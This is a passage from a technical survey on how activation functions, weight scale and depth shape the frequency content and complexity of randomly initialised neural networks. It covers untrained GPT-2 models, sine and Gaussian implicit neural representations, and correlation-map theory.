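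Teney and colleagues saw the same failure without gradient descent. Chiang and colleagues had earlier found that networks with random weights tend to predict new examples well if they happen to fit the training examples. Teney and colleagues reproduced this result with an ordinary multilayer perceptron but not with the Fourier network, so fitting the training examples is not enough to ensure good predictions on new ones, even when the weights come from random search.

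### Untrained language models

A language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it. It can write a sequence by repeatedly adding its prediction to the text. If similar contexts usually lead to the same prediction, the sequence should contain many repetitions and compress well, so its compressibility indirectly measures the complexity of the function the model computes.

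Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, tested this on GPT-2, a transformer language model. Its attention layers, which bring in information from earlier tokens, alternate with small multilayer perceptrons. The researchers generated a million binary sequences of ten symbols, giving GPT-2 new random weights for each one. They scored each sequence by the length of the shortest block that produces it when repeated, so 0000000000 scores 1 and 0101010101 scores 2. Sequences with lower scores were exponentially more probable. The untrained models also predicted the next symbol better than chance when the true sequence was simple.

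The preference was much harder to see in longer sequences. Over 100,000 sequences of length 100, the average score was 98.36 for uniformly random symbols and about 98.0 for untrained GPT-2 models of three sizes. Trained models scored between 46 and 61. The difference between random symbols and untrained models is statistically beyond doubt because the sample is so large, but it is less than 1% of the change that training would need to produce to reach a score near 50.

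The score is also crude, since only exact repetition lowers it. A sequence of ninety-nine 0s followed by a single 1 gets the maximum of 100. The small difference may therefore understate how regular the sequences are.

Teney and colleagues used a different test that also let them change the architecture. They gave GPT-2 random weights, prompted it with one random token, and generated 100 tokens, always choosing the most probable one. This rule turns even a slight but consistent preference for a token into constant repetition. They compressed the token numbers with the Lempel-Ziv algorithm and averaged the results over 1,000 sequences, each from a new random network.

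The standard model, which has GELU activations and 12 blocks, produced fairly simple sequences. Replacing GELU with ReLU made them simpler, while SELU, tanh and sine made them more complex. With Gaussian activations, complexity started low but rose above that of most other activations with a larger scaling factor in layer normalisation, which sets the size of the values entering each block. Greater depth widened the differences between activations. Most of these results match those for the multilayer perceptrons, except that SELU behaved like ReLU there and like tanh here.

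The curves for SELU, tanh and sine also have "shoulders", where the steady rise with scale is interrupted. The authors have no explanation for these, but suggest a connection with negative outputs, which these three functions produce most.

Later work on untrained transformers offers a partial mechanism. Li, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Are Born Biased*, fed 2,000 random sequences to a small untrained model based on GPT-2. The next token it predicted most often came up 58.5 times as often as in a baseline of random choices, and redrawing the weights changed which token this was. They traced this to the internal representations of different inputs, which came to point in similar directions. The average cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors with the same direction and 0 for two at right angles, was 0.46 in the full model, 0.25 without attention, and nearly zero with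 attention alone. The perceptrons therefore start the effect and attention amplifies it.

The cause is an activation function whose average output is not zero. This average adds the same component to the representation of every input. For two unrelated inputs and a wide layer, the expected similarity after one layer is

(E φ(z))² / E[φ(z)²],

where z is the normally distributed value that enters a neuron. Li and colleagues proved that it equals 1/π for ReLU and rises towards 1 over many simplified layers, while it stays at zero for tanh. The table applies the formula to the other activation functions, with a standard deviation of 0.55 for z, which is about what Li and colleagues found with layer normalisation.

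| Activation | Similarity after one layer | Sequences from untrained GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.97 | Simple at first, complex at large scales |
| ReLU | 0.32 | Simpler than with GELU |
| GELU | 0.11 | Fairly simple |
| SELU | 0.007 | More complex than with GELU |
| tanh, sine | 0 | More complex than with GELU |

The agreement is close, and a shared direction also accounts for SELU, whose positive and negative outputs nearly cancel. It fits the Gaussian curve too, because a tenfold increase in the spread of z lowers the Gaussian value to 0.25. The same increase raises the GELU value to 0.31, which should make the sequences more repetitive, but Teney and colleagues found that complexity rises with scale. A shared direction can therefore explain much of the effect of swapping activation functions, but not the whole effect of scale. The preference for one token was also far weaker in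 a small model based on LLaMA-2, a later language model from Meta. In 10,000 trials, its most frequent token came up less than 0.1% of the time, compared with 2.6% to 6.75% for the GPT-2 version of the same size.

*Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (2022) studies transformers that read a string of 0s and 1s and answer yes or no. It measures their sensitivity, the number of single-symbol changes to a string that would flip the answer. When weights were drawn from a uniform distribution, random transformers were heavily skewed towards low sensitivity compared with LSTMs, an older type of sequence model. With the usual starting distributions, both had low sensitivity, and the transformers' was somewhat lower.

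*Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) proves a related result for a range of starting distributions. If the input is long enough, a random transformer has, with probability 1, at least one string for which no single change flips the answer. This preference for low sensitivity differs from a preference for short descriptions. For example, the function that returns the first symbol has a short description, but its sensitivity is exactly 1 on every string, so it never meets the condition. The paper predicts that transformers will be effectively unable to learn it.

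### Small networks and missing proofs

The heatmaps of Teney and colleagues cover only functions of two inputs. Real tasks often have hundreds or thousands, and average frequency may depend on depth and weight scale differently there. The grid is also too coarse for functions with more than 32 cycles across the square, which appear as slower waves or as noise, so the highest scores don't distinguish fast functions from even faster ones. The GPT-2 experiment uses a much larger network, but it follows only one sequence per network and so gives little information about how the function behaves on other contexts.

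*Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (Dunbar and Aaronson, 2025) complements these simulations with a mathematical analysis of very wide and deep networks. The biases are zero, and the weight scale keeps the typical size of the values constant from layer to layer. Under an approximation that ignores small effects of finite width, the outputs for different inputs become nearly independent as depth grows if and only if the activation function φ is nonlinear and E φ(z) = 0 for a standard normal z. This condition holds for tanh but not for ReLU or GELU, which agrees with the heatmaps.

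For tanh, their choice corresponds to α of about 1.6 in the hidden layers, so the theorem does not mean that tanh networks are complex at every scale. The theorem also does not group the Gaussian bump with tanh, because the bump is always positive and so its outputs stay correlated to some degree at any depth. A function can still vary quickly when its outputs are partly correlated.

The theorem also qualifies the special status of ReLU, because the low frequencies of random ReLU networks depend on how one draws the biases as well as on the shape of ReLU. Subtracting 1/√(2π), about 0.40, from ReLU brings its average to zero, and deep random networks with this shifted version have nearly independent outputs. The shift adds no new functions, because changing the biases in the next layer can undo it. It only ties each bias to the sum of the weights entering the same neuron, whereas Teney and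 colleagues draw the biases independently.

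## Weight scale and the frequencies of a network

A network with one hidden layer is enough to show why larger weights raise the frequencies of sine and Gaussian networks but leave those of ReLU networks low. With one input x, each hidden neuron adds a multiple of φ(wx + b) to the output, where φ is the activation function. Raising the weight w squeezes the graph of φ horizontally, and changing the bias b shifts it sideways.

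### One neuron at different weights

Squeezing a graph to half its width doubles the frequency of every wave in it. If an activation function φ has strength |φ̂(k)| at frequency k, then φ(wx + b) has strength |φ̂(k/w)|/|w| at that frequency. The bias b changes only the phases. Here k is an angular frequency, so a wave of frequency k completes k/π cycles between x = −1 and x = 1.

| Activation | Strength of φ(wx + b) at frequency k > 0 | Effect of doubling w |
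|---|---|---|
| Sine | A single spike at k = \|w\| | The frequency doubles |
| Gaussian | (√(2π)/\|w\|) · exp(−k²/2w²) | The range of frequencies doubles |
| tanh | (π/\|w\|) / sinh(πk/2\|w\|) | The range doubles, under a fixed ceiling of 2/k |
| ReLU | \|w\|/k² | Every frequency doubles in strength |

A sine neuron has a single frequency, which grows without limit in proportion to the size of its weight. A Gaussian neuron is a bump about 1/|w| wide, and narrower bumps contain higher frequencies. Its spectrum always peaks at zero frequency, but its average frequency also grows in proportion to the weight, at about 0.8|w|.

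As its weight grows, a tanh neuron sharpens into a step from −1 to 1 and then barely changes. A perfect step has strength 2/k at frequency k, and a tanh neuron cannot exceed that at any weight. On a 64-point grid, the neuron's sampled values stop changing once its rise fits between two neighbouring points. Larger weights therefore cannot raise the frequencies of a single layer of tanh neurons without limit.

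For ReLU, the weight appears only as an overall factor. Doubling it makes the ramp twice as steep but doesn't change the balance between low and high frequencies, because the kink has no width for a larger weight to narrow.

### A whole layer of sine neurons

Take a network f(x) = Σ aⱼ sin(wⱼx + bⱼ) whose output weights aⱼ are independent with mean zero. The covariance of its outputs at x and y is proportional to the average of sin(wx + b) sin(wy + b), which equals

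½ cos(w(x − y)) − ½ cos(w(x + y) + 2b).

If the phase b is uniform over a full turn, the second term averages to zero. If w is normal with standard deviation s, the first averages to

½ exp(−s²r²/2), where r = |x − y|.

With s = 10, the correlation between two outputs is 0.61 at a distance of 0.1 and only 0.01 at a distance of 0.3. Doubling s halves the distances at which the correlation falls to these values. The power spectrum, which is the Fourier transform of the covariance, is a bell curve of width s. It matches the distribution of the weights because each neuron supplies one frequency. The same formula holds for several inputs, with r as the straight-line distance.

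*Simple initialization and parametrization of sinusoidal networks via their kernel bandwidth* (de Avila Belbute-Peres and Kolter, 2022) works this out for biases that are also normal. When both weights and biases are multiplied by ω, the second term has a factor of exp(−2ω²), which is negligible once ω exceeds 2. The paper also considers weights drawn uniformly from −c to c, which give a covariance of the form sin(cωr)/(cωr). Its spectrum is flat up to cω and zero beyond it.

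Teney and colleagues draw their biases from −1 to 1, which is less than a third of a full turn, so the second term is multiplied by about 0.45 rather than averaging to zero. When the weights are tiny, both cosines hardly vary and the network computes nearly a constant. When the weights are large, the second term matters only near y = −x, where it makes outputs at opposite points negatively correlated. The frequencies still grow in proportion to the weights.

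### Positive homogeneity

ReLU satisfies φ(cz) = cφ(z) for every c above zero, a property called positive homogeneity. Multiplying a hidden layer's weights and biases by c therefore multiplies the layer's output by c. In a network with one hidden layer and no output bias, this scales the network's function by c without changing its shape or Fourier complexity, for every draw of the weights.

One can get the same effect by multiplying the activation function's input by a constant c, called a prefactor, which gives φ(c(Wx + b)). Teney and colleagues use prefactors in some of their training experiments because a prefactor changes the scale without altering the weights.

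With two hidden layers, a shared prefactor no longer leaves the shape of a ReLU function quite intact. The second layer computes

φ(c(W₂ · cφ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂)) = c² φ(W₂φ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂/c),

so its bias shrinks relative to the values it receives. To preserve the shape exactly, one would have to multiply the second layer's biases by c² while multiplying its weights by c.

### Larger weights with fixed biases

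The heatmaps of Teney and colleagues are a harder case, because α multiplies the weights but not the biases. For ReLU, positive homogeneity now gives

φ(αwx + b) = αφ(wx + b/α).

The neuron's kink lies at x = −b/(αw). With w = 1 and b = 0.5, it is at −1.25 (outside the domain) for α = 0.4, at −0.5 for α = 1, and at −0.05 for α = 10. Small weights therefore move kinks out of the domain and leave a straight line inside it, while large weights move the kinks toward the origin.

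With two inputs and 256 neurons in the first layer, about 15% of the creases cross the square at α = 1 and about 93% at α = 10, where a crease typically passes about 0.4 from the centre. So the shape of a random ReLU function changes across the heatmap, but the scores stay low because a kink adds little high frequency wherever it lies. The Fourier score can even fall as a kink moves inwards. On a 64-point line, a straight line scores 8.7 because its ends do not meet, while a V with its kink in the middle scores 2.1.

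As α grows further, the relative effect of the biases shrinks as 1/α in the first layer and 1/α² in the second. The function approaches that of a network without biases, which is linear along every ray from the origin. Larger weights then only make it steeper. This explains the flat ReLU heatmap better than positive homogeneity alone, which would require the biases to grow with the weights.

For one hidden layer with fixed biases and any activation function φ, raising α is like zooming out, because φ(αwx + b) is φ(wx + b) evaluated at αx. Apart from the height of the output, the function on [−1, 1] at α = 10 is the function on [−10, 10] at α = 1. A sine network keeps oscillating however far one zooms out, but zooming out on a tanh or Gaussian network with one input eventually reveals little new detail, because its steps or bumps gather near zero and the function is nearly flat farther out.

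With two inputs, the edges of a one-layer tanh network fan out from the middle of the square. At α = 50, the top of the tanh heatmap, they typically pass within about 0.08 of the centre, again assuming 256 neurons. Spreading detail over the whole square would require biases that grow with the weights, or more layers.

### GELU between a straight line and ReLU

GELU is zΦ(z), so multiplying its input by c and dividing its output by c gives

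GELU(cz)/c = zΦ(cz).

When c is small, Φ(cz) is close to ½ for all the inputs that occur, so the rescaled GELU, zΦ(cz), is close to the straight line z/2. When c is large, Φ(cz) jumps almost directly from 0 to 1 at the origin, so the rescaled GELU is close to ReLU. The largest gap between them is 0.17/c, so they are almost indistinguishable at c = 10.

A one-layer GELU network with small weights is nearly linear. Larger weights give it rounded creases that sharpen towards those of ReLU. Its complexity therefore rises with weight scale, but only slightly, because the creases get no sharper than ReLU's. Swish also goes from nearly linear at small weights to nearly ReLU at large ones. At small weights, SELU is close to a line with a mild kink at zero, with a slope of 1.76 for negative inputs and 1.05 for positive inputs. At large weights, it approaches a multiple of ReLU.

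Tanh also lacks positive homogeneity, so the lack of this property does not by itself explain why the rise is slight. The functions differ in their shape at large scales, where GELU looks like ReLU and tanh looks like a step, while sine does not approach any simpler function. In deep networks, their shapes at intermediate scales also matter. An untrained GPT-2 produced more complex sequences with GELU than with ReLU, so ReLU does not always set the upper limit on complexity.

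### Layer normalisation

For each input, layer normalisation subtracts the mean of all the values in a layer and divides by their standard deviation. Teney and colleagues placed it just before each activation function. Multiplying the layer's weights and biases by c multiplies the values, their mean and their standard deviation by c, so the factor cancels.

With fixed biases the cancellation is incomplete, because normalising αWx + b gives the same result as normalising Wx + b/α. The remaining dependence on α fades as α grows. In their measurements, weight scale had essentially no effect on the complexity of networks with layer normalisation, whichever activation function they used.

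Normalisation works by keeping the typical input to φ at size 1. If the inputs are roughly normally distributed, more than 99% of them lie between −π and π, so even a sine neuron stays within a single period. Normalising the first layer of a network without biases also removes all information about distance from the origin, because the points x and 2x give identical normalised values.

Most versions of layer normalisation then multiply each value by a learned factor γ, which starts at 1, and add a learned offset. Apart from the offset, the activation function φ receives γz, so γ is a prefactor. If φ is sensitive to scale, training can restore that sensitivity by changing γ. Teney and colleagues interpret γ as a way to learn a shift in complexity with one number instead of a whole weight matrix.

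### Sine networks that represent images

People who train implicit neural representations, which are networks that each store a single picture or sound, have had to choose the weight scale deliberately. Fine detail requires high frequencies, and plain ReLU networks tend to blur it.

*Implicit Neural Representations with Periodic Activation Functions* (Sitzmann, Martel and colleagues, 2020) introduced a sine network called SIREN. Its first layer computes sin(ω₀Wx + b) with ω₀ = 30, and the entries of W are drawn uniformly between −1/n and 1/n, where n is the number of inputs. With two inputs, the frequency along each axis can reach 15 radians per unit, or just under five waves across a picture whose coordinates run from −1 to 1. After multiplication by ω₀, the range of the weights is almost a hundred times as wide as Glorot and Bengio's range for a first layer of 256 neurons.

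The hidden layers have much smaller weights, between −√(6/n) and √(6/n), where n is now the number of neurons in the previous layer. Such weights have variance 2/n. The sine of a widely spread input has variance ½, so a weighted sum over n neurons has variance n × 2/n × ½ = 1. Sitzmann and colleagues found that a sine layer roughly preserves frequencies while its inputs stay below π in size, and raises them when its inputs are larger. The first layer therefore largely sets the network's frequencies.

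A SIREN stored a 300-frame video with a peak signal-to-noise ratio of nearly 30 decibels, about 5 decibels better than a ReLU network, which means roughly a third of the squared error. Uniform weights chosen with less care gave poor accuracy and slow convergence. A recent review, *Implicit Neural Representations* (2026), still gives ω₀ = 30 and describes the sine, the weight ranges and ω₀ as parts of one coordinated design.

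Sitzmann and colleagues also noticed that training is faster when every layer has the prefactor ω₀ and the hidden weights are made 30 times smaller to compensate. The initial function has the same distribution, because scaling the prefactor is equivalent to scaling the weights in an untrained network. But gradient descent behaves differently, because a given change to a stored weight now has 30 times the effect.

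### Choosing the scale for a given signal

An ω of 30 does not suit every signal. De Avila Belbute-Peres and Kolter tested this with a 512 by 512 picture made of two waves, one with 128 cycles across it and one with 32. They trained sine networks with normally distributed weights and different values of ω. The networks began to learn the 32-cycle wave efficiently at ω around 4, but needed ω around 16 to learn both.

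This suggested setting ω to about an eighth of the highest frequency in the signal. Samples can record at most half as many cycles as there are samples, a limit called the Nyquist frequency. For a 512 by 512 photograph, that limit is 256 cycles along each side, so the rule gives 256/8 = 32, which was the best value in their search. For two audio clips of roughly 300,000 and 500,000 samples, the rule gives 18,750 and 31,250, and the best values were 15,000 and 32,000.

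For networks trained on half the pixels, chosen in a checkerboard pattern, the best ω for predicting the other half was 16, again in line with the rule. The error on the held-out pixels was less than half that of SIREN. Networks with a larger ω fitted the training pixels equally well but gave noise at the held-out pixels.

The one-layer calculation does not produce the factor of eight. With two inputs and ω = 32, the weights of their first layer have a standard deviation of 32 radians per unit, or about 10 cycles across the picture. The highest frequency in the photograph is 25 times that. The higher frequencies must come from the hidden layers and training, and in their experiments the first-layer weights did grow during training when ω was small. The rule is empirical and happens to work for their architecture.

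Hidden weights affect the frequencies of a sine network because a sine of a sine contains new frequencies. With a hidden weight a, the function sin(a sin θ) contains waves at odd multiples of the original frequency. The wave at triple the frequency is 4% as strong as the wave at the original frequency when a = 1, and 91% as strong when a = 3. *Tuning the Frequencies* (Novello, Aldana and colleagues, 2024) extends this to many first-layer waves, whose frequencies combine in whole-number sums and differences. For example, first-layer waves of frequency 1 and 20 can produce 19 and 21. The hidden weights control the strength of each combination that the first layer makes available.

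The training method TUNER controls both the first-layer frequencies and the hidden weights. It sets the first-layer frequencies to whole numbers and keeps them fixed during training. They reach only a third of the highest frequency wanted, and 70% of them come from a low-frequency region. TUNER also caps the hidden weights during training, so that combinations far above the first-layer frequencies stay weak. On an image with a limit of 128 cycles, first-layer frequencies up to 128 produced noisy gradients, while frequencies up to 43 did not.

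In *A new initialisation to Control Gradients in Sinusoidal Neural network*, Combette, Venaille and Pustelnik (2025) calculate that the variance of the values entering each sine in a deep SIREN settles near 0.8, not 1, so the squared gradient with respect to the input grows by a factor of about 1.2 per layer. They propose lowering the hidden weights instead, to between −√3/√n and √3/√n, with zero biases. Sine is nearly the identity for small inputs, so weights of variance 1/n pass on values and gradients at the same size.

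In their tests with 4 to 32 layers, most of the spectrum with the new weights stayed below ω₀ at every depth, whereas SIREN's spread well past it. They cannot fully explain how the spectrum avoids both growth and collapse. In an image test, they trained networks with ten hidden layers on 128 by 128 pixels and displayed the result at 512 by 512. The new weights kept edges sharp and added less noise than SIREN.

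Combette and colleagues recommend setting ω₀ at the Nyquist frequency rather than an eighth of it. The two recommendations probably don't conflict, because hidden layers that add fewer high frequencies need higher frequencies from the first layer. A value of ω₀ therefore means little unless the hidden weights are also specified.

If the weight scale is far too low for the signal's frequencies, training can fail entirely. In *Spectral Bottleneck in Deep Neural Networks*, Chandravamsi, Shenoy and colleagues (2025) tried to store a 150,000-sample audio clip dominated by high frequencies. SIREN reached at most about 23.5 decibels, even after they multiplied its input by a large factor, and bigger networks did not help. It also missed low frequencies that were well within its range.

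Their remedy adds normally distributed noise to the weights of the first two layers before training. The amount of noise depends on the signal's spectral centroid, an average frequency much like Fourier complexity. On eight artificial signals with progressively less low-frequency content, SIREN's accuracy declined and then collapsed after the fourth, while the version with noise did better on all eight. This supports matching the scale of the weights to the signal, but it does not show whether the initial frequencies themselves cause the improvement.

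### Gaussian activations and the two claims about them

Networks with non-periodic activations can also store fine detail. *Beyond Periodicity* (Ramasinghe and Lucey, 2021) used the Gaussian activation exp(−z²/2a²) with an adjustable width a, which is equivalent to multiplying z by a prefactor of 1/a. Edges blurred when a was too large, and the network added unwanted fluctuations when a was too small.

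They tested it on predicting how a three-dimensional scene looks from new angles. Networks for this task usually receive the coordinates as a set of sines and cosines, called a positional embedding, which helps them reproduce detail. Without one, an eight-layer Gaussian network reached 31.17 decibels and a ReLU network 26.55. With one, they reached 31.58 and 30.91, so the choice of activation mattered much less once the input contained high frequencies.

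Gaussian networks were also less sensitive to their initial weights. When Ramasinghe and Lucey drew these from an ordinary normal distribution instead of using SIREN's recipe, a sine network had not converged after 3,000 passes through the data, while a Gaussian one converged quickly. With SIREN's recipe, the two converged at similar rates. Ramasinghe and Lucey's criteria for a good activation function are that its slope is adjustable and varies over a considerable range of inputs. Standard tanh fails these criteria only because it has no width setting, which a prefactor would supply.

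*Spectral Gating via Damped Oscillations for Adaptive Implicit Neural Representations* (Costanzino, Zama Ramirez and colleagues, 2026) describes Gaussian activations as biased towards low frequencies, in contrast to the infinite bandwidth of sine activations. But Teney and colleagues group Gaussian with sine and tanh as functions that can become highly complex.

Both descriptions fit the one-neuron formula. The strength of a Gaussian neuron at frequency k is proportional to exp(−k²a²/2w²), which always falls as k rises, so in that sense low frequencies dominate at every scale. But the range extends to about |w|/a, so a large enough weight or a small enough width allows arbitrarily high frequencies. At a = 1, the average frequency of a Gaussian neuron is 0.8|w|, compared with |w| for a sine neuron with the same weight. Whether a Gaussian network counts as low-frequency or high-frequency therefore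 depends on its scale and on what it is compared with.

The claim that sine has infinite bandwidth needs the same qualification. A sine network can represent any frequency with suitable weights, but a random one with normally distributed weights has a spectrum of width s that also peaks at zero. With the wrong weight scale, SIREN and the Gaussian networks of Chandravamsi and colleagues both failed on the same audio clip, and the Gaussian networks output zero.

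Costanzino and colleagues let training choose the scale. Their activation function is A sin(ωz + p), where ω is a learnable prefactor, shared by a whole layer, and p is a learnable phase. The strength A is not free. It follows the formula for a damped oscillator, such as a weight on a spring in oil, driven at frequency ω:

A = ωₙ² / √((ωₙ² − ω²)² + (2ξωₙω)²).

Here ωₙ is the oscillator's natural frequency and ξ is its damping, both learnable. The paper shows that, for a single neuron, gradient descent lowers the damping, and so strengthens the wave, only if the target contains a regular component at the neuron's frequency. Random noise does not have this effect because it averages out over many samples.

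They start with ω = 40, ωₙ = 45 and ξ = 1/√2, and describe this as a suppressed starting state. The formula gives A ≈ 0.78, so the suppression is mild in one layer but compounds over several. The same settings matched or beat eight established designs across their tasks, without the per-signal tuning that the other methods need.

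## Depth and the frequencies of a network

Each layer of a deep network transforms the output of the layer before it. If each layer makes nearby points slightly less alike, many layers make them almost unrelated, and the network's output changes quickly from one to the other. If each layer makes points more alike, adding depth flattens the function. In very wide random networks, a single number determines which of these happens, and it depends on the activation function and the variances of the weights and biases.

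### The correlation map

The layer-by-layer formula for the covariance kernel becomes simpler if one follows only correlations. Suppose that two inputs send values with variance 1 and correlation u into a neuron of some hidden layer. In a very wide network with zero biases, the values they send into a neuron of the next layer have the correlation

κ(u) = E[φ(z₁) φ(z₂)] / E[φ(z)²],

where z, z₁ and z₂ are standard normal and z₁ and z₂ have correlation u. The function κ is the correlation map. Setting σ_w² = 1/E[φ(z)²] keeps the variance at 1 in every layer, so the same map applies each time, and a network with L hidden layers applies it L times. If the inputs lie on a sphere, the starting correlation is the cosine of the angle between them.

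Identical inputs stay identical, so κ(1) = 1. Two nearly identical inputs with correlation 1 − ε have a correlation of about 1 − κ'(1)ε after one layer and 1 − κ'(1)^L ε after L layers. The correlation's distance from 1 therefore shrinks towards zero with depth if the slope κ'(1) is below 1, and grows exponentially if the slope is above 1, until it is too large for this approximation. For an output of variance 1, each layer also multiplies the root-mean-square rate of change of the network's function around the sphere by √κ'(1).

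Differentiating κ gives

κ'(1) = E[φ'(z)²] / E[φ(z)²],

which compares the steepness of φ with the size of its outputs. One can also write κ as a power series p₀ + p₁u + p₂u² + …, whose coefficients are never negative and add up to 1. Each pₙ is the share of E[φ(z)²] that comes from the Hermite polynomial of degree n, so the slope, p₁ + 2p₂ + 3p₃ + …, is the average degree of the activation function. A constant part pulls this average below 1, and curvature pulls it above. An activation function whose average output is zero has no constant part, so its slope exceeds 1 unless it is a straight line. Tanh and sine are both of this kind.

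### Slopes worked out by hand

*Spectral Complexity of Deep Neural Networks* (Di Lillo, Marinucci and colleagues, 2024) classifies activation functions by this slope. The table gives four cases with zero biases, where a is a prefactor.

| Activation | κ(u) | κ'(1) |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | [u(π − arccos u) + √(1 − u²)] / π | 1 |
| exp(−a²z²/2) | √[(1 + 2a²) / ((1 + a²)² − a⁴u²)] | a⁴ / (1 + 2a²) |
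| cos(az) | cosh(a²u) / cosh(a²) | a² tanh(a²) |
| sin(az) | sinh(a²u) / sinh(a²) | a² coth(a²) |

For ReLU, κ'(u) = 1 − arccos(u)/π, which is exactly 1 at u = 1 and less than 1 elsewhere. The slope reaches 1 because ReLU's constant part, a share of 0.32, lowers it by as much as the curvature raises it. For the Gaussian, the slope at u = 1 is 1/3 when a = 1 and rises above 1 once a exceeds √(1 + √2) ≈ 1.55. This slope depends on the width of the bump but not its height.

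The slope for the cosine passes 1 at a ≈ 1.10, whereas the slope for the sine is above 1 for every a. Although a quarter-turn shift converts one function into the other, their slopes differ because the biases are zero. With biases spread evenly over a full turn, both functions give κ(u) = exp(−a²(1 − u)), with slope a².

The next table follows two pairs of inputs through the layers. One pair starts with correlation 0.9 (an angle of 26 degrees) and the other with correlation 0.2 (78 degrees). The Gaussian and the sine have a = 1.

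| Activation | Start | 1 layer | 2 layers | 5 layers | 10 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.9 | 0.910 | 0.918 | 0.937 | 0.956 |
| ReLU | 0.2 | 0.425 | 0.560 | 0.760 | 0.879 |
| Gaussian | 0.9 | 0.970 | 0.990 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Gaussian | 0.2 | 0.870 | 0.962 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Sine | 0.9 | 0.873 | 0.841 | 0.710 | 0.428 |
| Sine | 0.2 | 0.171 | 0.146 | 0.091 | 0.041 |

The Gaussian network is practically constant after five layers. The ReLU network also raises the correlation of every pair, but by less with each layer. The closer pair's correlation rises by 0.010 in the first layer and by 0.003 in the tenth. In the sine network, both correlations approach zero. After ten layers, two inputs must be within about 7 degrees of each other for the sine network's outputs to have a correlation of 0.9.

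### Three regimes

Di Lillo and colleagues express this in terms of frequency by expanding the random function in spherical harmonics, the equivalent of sine waves on a sphere. A harmonic of degree ℓ has up to ℓ full waves around the sphere, and degree 0 is the constant. The theorem applies to the infinitely wide network and assumes that κ has a continuous derivative. The dimension of the sphere's surface is d, which is 2 for an ordinary sphere.

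- **Low-disorder, κ'(1) < 1.** The function approaches a random constant as depth grows, and the average degree falls to zero at least as fast as κ'(1)^L.
- **Sparse, κ'(1) = 1.** The function again approaches a constant in mean square, but the average squared degree stays between 1 and d.
- **High-disorder, κ'(1) > 1.** The function does not approach a constant, and the average squared degree grows in proportion to κ'(1)^L.

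The averages weight each degree by its share of the variance. The theorem rests on the slope of the network's covariance at u = 1, to which a harmonic of degree ℓ contributes ℓ(ℓ + d − 1)/d. By the chain rule, this slope is κ'(1)^L, so on an ordinary sphere the average of ℓ(ℓ + 1) is 2κ'(1)^L at any depth. For ReLU this average is always 2. As depth grows, the constant takes up more of the variance, so a shrinking share must sit at ever higher degrees, as sharp local features.

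The regimes also have a geometric form. Di Lillo, Marinucci and colleagues (2025), in *Fractal and Regular Geometry of Deep Neural Networks*, calculate the expected length of a contour line, the set of points where the output equals some level t. On an ordinary sphere it is

2π κ'(1)^(L/2) e^(−t²/2).

For ReLU, the zero contour is on average as long as the equator, whatever the depth. The formula applies only if the activation function has a finite slope. A function with a jump, such as a step from 0 to 1, has an infinite slope at the jump, and the network's contours are fractals. Their dimension, 2 − (1/2)^L, approaches that of the whole surface as the depth L increases. A tanh with very large weights resembles a step but remains smooth, so its contours have a finite expected length.

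### Spectra measured on the sphere

Di Lillo and colleagues (2024) also sampled random networks with 500 neurons per layer, zero biases and inputs on an ordinary sphere. The table gives the highest degree needed to account for a given share of the variance.

| Depth | ReLU, 99% | tanh, 50% | tanh, 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 20 | 4 | 3 | 15 |
| 40 | 3 | 15 | 135 |
| 60 | 2 | 77 | 547 |
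| 80 | 1 | 399 | above 1,537 |

At depth 80, a constant and a single slow wave account for 99% of a ReLU network's variance, while a tanh network of the same depth needs more than 1,500 degrees to reach that share.

The theory predicts the rate of growth as well as its direction. Numerical integration gives a slope of 1.178 for tanh at unit variance, so typical degrees should grow by a factor of √1.178 per layer, or 5.1 every 20 layers. The degree that covers half the variance rises from 15 to 77 and then to 399, by factors of 5.1 and 5.2.

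The size of the variations follows the same pattern. At depth 20, the average highest and lowest outputs differed by 0.00003 for the Gaussian with a = 1, by 1.3 for ReLU and by 5.8 for tanh. The networks tested were much wider than they were deep. Di Lillo and colleagues leave open what happens when width and depth grow together, but expect it to depend on the ratio between the two.

Yang and Salman did similar calculations for inputs made of 128 numbers, each −1 or 1. Here, a component's degree is how many of those numbers are multiplied together in it. They varied depth from 1 to 128 layers and found that higher-degree components reach their largest share of the variance in deeper networks. Beyond the best depth for a given degree, its share falls. This happened with both ReLU and erf, an S-curve much like tanh, but depth mattered far more for erf.

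However, depth cannot reverse the spectrum. Yang and Salman proved that an individual component of degree k + 2 never has more variance than one of degree k, for any activation function, depth or weight scale. High-degree components can still account for most of the total variance because there are many more of them. A deep chaotic network therefore approaches a flat spectrum.

### Whether GELU is low-disorder

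Di Lillo and colleagues list GELU as low-disorder, which would mean that its networks flatten out faster than ReLU networks as depth grows. Teney and colleagues measured a slight rise in complexity instead. The listing appears to be a mistake, because the slope formula gives

κ'(1) = 0.456 / 0.425 = 1.07,

which puts GELU in the high-disorder regime. The power series confirms it without any further integrals. The constant part of GELU has a share of 18.7% and the linear part 58.8%. The remaining 22.5% has degree 2 or more, so the average degree is at least 1.04.

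The conclusion holds for any variance of the values entering GELU. With zero biases, the slope is above 1 at every variance and peaks at about 1.07. The slope tends to 1 when the values are very small, where GELU is nearly a straight line, and when they are very large, where GELU is nearly ReLU.

A slope this close to 1 has little effect in a shallow network. Over six layers, the greatest depth in the heatmaps of Teney and colleagues, a slope of 1.07 makes the function 23% steeper relative to its spread. The increase is 63% for tanh at unit variance and 126% for sine with a = 1.

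*Avoiding Kernel Fixed Points* (Tsuchida, Pearce and colleagues, 2020) derives the covariance kernel of GELU exactly and reaches a compatible result. In a deep ReLU network, the correlation between any two inputs of equal length converges to 1. GELU networks can avoid this. At unit variance, the paper's formula implies that correlations settle at about 0.76, so distant inputs keep fairly similar outputs while very close ones slowly separate. Random networks with 3,000 neurons per layer matched the predicted curves.

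Tsuchida and colleagues then used these kernels to fit noisy samples of a sine curve on a circle, at depths from 1 to 64. Deep ReLU kernels underfitted and deep GELU kernels overfitted. The researchers describe the flattening in ReLU networks as regularisation that grows with depth, and stress that it is neither good nor bad in itself.

### Order and chaos at different weight scales

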